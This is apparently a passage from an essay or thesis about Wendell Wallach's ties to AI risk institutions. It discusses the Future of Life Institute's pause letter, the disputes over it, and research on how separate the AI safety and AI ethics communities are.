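The grant, the conferences and a few people who worked with both groups could support the claim that Wallach joined the AI risk institutions. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, became an adviser to Wallach's congress. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who had surveyed soft law with Marchant at Arizona State University, went to work on AI policy for the institute, where he helped write a proposed definition of general-purpose AI, a subject that mattered to European legislators at the time. Gutierrez is the clearest example of someone taking governance expertise from Marchant's centre to an AI risk institution, but he was a policy analyst, not a machine ethicist.

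Wallach also kept in touch with people who worked on advanced AI. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), he interviewed Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing. Wallach said he had known Tse for many years from forums on AI ethics and AI safety. Tse belonged to the network that the UN's advisory body on AI consulted and was affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies the effects of advanced systems. Ng was helping to write an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI under Yoshua Bengio.

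Ng said that some influential people in the West had described AI as a contest in which China wouldn't act to reduce the risks, and the interview was partly about whether they were right. Although the interview was not a collaboration, and Wallach may only have wanted his listeners to hear about China, he discussed the risks of the most advanced models on a podcast that he and Kaspersen had started to discuss inequality.

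Tse's career is hard to assign to either side, which suggests a third interpretation. Both groups may have come to work on governance, so that someone could move into it without choosing between them.

The pause letter gives this some support. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls for dedicated AI regulators, auditing and certification, liability for harm, watermarks to identify synthetic content, and institutions to cope with economic disruption. Wallach and Marchant had recommended certification and liability for years, though they preferred to try softer measures before creating a new regulator. Six months later, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which signatories again asked for regulation of advanced AI.

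The pause letter also calls for tracking large pools of computing power. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen had the same idea, but partly to detect monopolies, whereas the letter's purpose was to monitor dangerous systems. One register could serve both purposes, but people who agree on creating it may disagree about what to do with it. If it showed that only three companies could train the most powerful models, someone worried about extinction might be relieved that there were so few to watch, while Wallach would probably have seen a reason to break up their control.

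The two groups also disagreed publicly despite their shared demands. The pause letter's first reference is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors publicly objected to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that fearmongering about powerful "digital minds" drew attention away from the companies responsible for present harms.

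The Future of Life Institute has since given more space to present harms. In October 2023 it published a joint letter with Encode Justice, a youth group, about current harms as well as future threats. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns that companies are replacing people in more and more roles and concentrating power in unaccountable institutions. Wallach had been making that complaint since at least 2021. The institute has moved toward his position on this subject more than he has moved toward the institute's, although there is no sign that he caused the change.

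Mainstream politicians moved toward the AI risk institutions. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) recounts the speech in its review of the unstated assumptions behind arguments about existential risk from AI. Her repetition of an AI risk institution's main claim suggests that by 2023 that community was harder to distinguish from the policy mainstream than it had been when Wallach wrote his book.

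Some researchers had wanted this. Seth Baum, who runs an institute on global catastrophic risk, argued in a 2018 paper that people focused on near-term AI ("presentists") and long-term AI ("futurists") had a common interest in making AI benefit society, and that the same policies could often serve both. He thought it would usually be practical to emphasise near-term AI, since more people cared about it. Wallach expressed a similar hope in 2019, that institutions built for existing AI would be ready if AGI came. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote in 2019 that dividing the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake, because the two sets of problems are connected.

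Researchers don't seem to have followed this advice much. In 2025 Roytburg and Miller published a study of 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve major conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 percent of collaborations were between people in the same field. About 5 percent of the papers accounted for over 85 percent of the links between the two fields, so the connection depended on a small number of people. Removing a few of them from the data made the fields much more separate.

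These figures are good evidence that the technical research communities are still largely separate. They are weaker evidence about governance, because lawyers, diplomats and philosophers mostly publish elsewhere. Such a sample would capture little of Wallach's work with Marchant and Kaspersen. It would also miss the connection between a law professor and an alignment researcher who advised the same parliament, unless they also wrote a conference paper together.
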